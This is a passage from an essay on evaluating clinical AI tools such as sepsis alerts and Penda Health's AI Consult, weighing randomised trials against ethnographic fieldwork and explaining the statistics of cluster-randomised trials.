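| Study | What differed between the groups | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | The score, training and champions together | Fewer deaths in hospital and shorter stays |
| Penda Health, 2025 | Access to the tool, and later coaching and faster software | No clear difference |
| Penda Health, 2026 | Access to the tool | No clear difference |
| TREWS | How quickly clinicians confirmed the alert | Fewer deaths after quick confirmation |
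| COMPOSER | The period before or after the launch | Fewer deaths after the launch |
| Bailey and colleagues | Whether the nurse manager received alerts | No difference |

Penda's first study came closest to testing the way a hospital or clinic introduces a tool, although it changed several things at once. No study varied the make-up of the development team. CONCERN's results are consistent with the view that nurses should help design hospital software, but also with the view that nursing records contain unusually good data.

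### Do trials miss what matters?

Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst question the evidence from trials because they object to the assumption that a technology has an effect researchers can measure in one place and reproduce in another. An experiment measures things chosen in advance, such as deaths or the time a task takes, and can miss how staff share work or who has permission to do what. They prefer ethnography for studying technology in complicated social settings, and judge it by its own standards. The researcher should spend long enough in the setting, give an explanation that makes sense to the people there, and question what they take for granted.

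Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst's most striking example is a children's hospital that introduced a computer system for ordering drugs. The hospital expected the death rate to fall, but it rose from 2.80% to 6.57%. Previously, a doctor could order drugs while a very sick child was still on the way, and a nurse would have them ready. With the new system, doctors couldn't order drugs until the child had arrived and staff had completed the registration. Each order then took a minute or two instead of a few seconds, and the screen sometimes froze. They argue that even this simple description explains a great deal, and that proper fieldwork would have explained more.

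The example also supports the other side. Staff could see the delays, but only a count of deaths showed how serious the problem might be. That count was a before-and-after comparison, so it could not prove that the system was responsible, but the description of the delays made this much more believable.

Defenders of trials argue that only a comparison can show what would have happened without the tool. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst cite a 2009 paper by Lilford and colleagues for the view that controlled experiments are the most reliable evidence. The Penda studies show why defenders of trials distrust clinicians' impressions. All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% said substantially, but neither study found a clear benefit to patients. One clinician told Michigan Public that an alert had led her to find a baby's heart defect she would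 otherwise have missed. Her account shows that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or how often it distracts clinicians from something else.

The same studies also show that a trial on its own can miss why a tool has little effect. If the first Penda study had ended in February, it would have found little effect on treatment, and readers might have blamed the model or stubborn clinicians. People had to watch the clinicians at work to discover that the advice was arriving late.

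A trial can include such observation from the start. Researchers would randomise wards to use the tool or not, measure the same outcomes on all of them, and place ethnographers on some wards in both groups. The comparison would show whether patients did better, and the fieldwork would help explain why. Observing the wards without the tool matters too, because staff there might copy colleagues who have it, which would lead the trial to underestimate the tool's effect.

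Researchers have done some work on how clinicians view these tools. The CONCERN team planned interviews about whether clinicians understood and trusted the score. A study alongside the 2026 Penda trial found that clinical officers saw AI Consult as an aid that made them more thorough and left them in charge. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS. But interviews can miss what an ethnographer might see, such as a clinician dismissing a red alert without reading it.

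Observers doing fieldwork may find a fault in the tool halfway through a trial. If the team corrects it, early and late patients receive different versions, but if the team leaves it to keep the tool the same throughout, some patients may receive worse care. The CONCERN team allowed for this by planning updates between phases of the trial.

### Why a decisive study is so hard

A trial that randomises hospitals needs far more patients than one that randomises individuals. Patients in the same hospital share doctors, routines and equipment, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, the share of variation in an outcome that comes from differences between hospitals.

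Take an invented trial with 20 hospitals, 200 patients in each, and a correlation of only 0.01. The "design effect" is the number by which the researchers must divide their sample:

design effect = 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 = 2.99

effective number of patients = 4,000 ÷ 2.99 ≈ 1,340

If 10% of patients die under usual care and half the hospitals are in each group, this trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 6%, which is a larger fall than most tools could plausibly achieve. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 8%, a trial would need about 6,400 patients if their outcomes were independent, but about 19,000 if it recruited 200 from each of 96 hospitals.

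Recruiting more patients in the same 20 hospitals would hardly help. With 2,000 patients in each, the design effect rises to 20.99, and the 40,000 patients are equivalent to about 1,910 individually randomised ones. The effective number cannot exceed 2,000 (20 ÷ 0.01), however many patients join. The Penda trial had a milder problem because it randomised individual clinicians, with about 90 patients each, and its planners assumed a design effect of 1.5.

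To find out whether social scientists improve care, researchers would have to randomise development teams to work with or without one. Suppose eight teams each build a sepsis alert, four with an ethnographer and four without, and hospitals use each alert for 500 patients. If the correlation among patients who share a team's tool is again 0.01, the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent patients. Teams may well differ more than hospitals do, since one might have a much better programmer. With a correlation of 0.05, the same patients provide only as much information as about 150 independent patients, and one unusually good or bad team could decide the result.

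The study would also take a lot of work. If each alert took as much work as Sepsis Watch, the eight teams would need about 64,000 hours, or a year's work from 32 people. Researchers could avoid much of this work by giving all the teams the same model and asking them only to adapt and introduce it. They could also measure something more common than death, such as whether staff act on a correct alert in time, so the study would need fewer patients. But an improvement on that measure might not help patients. In the Penda trials, clinicians' recorded decisions improved without a clear benefit to patients.
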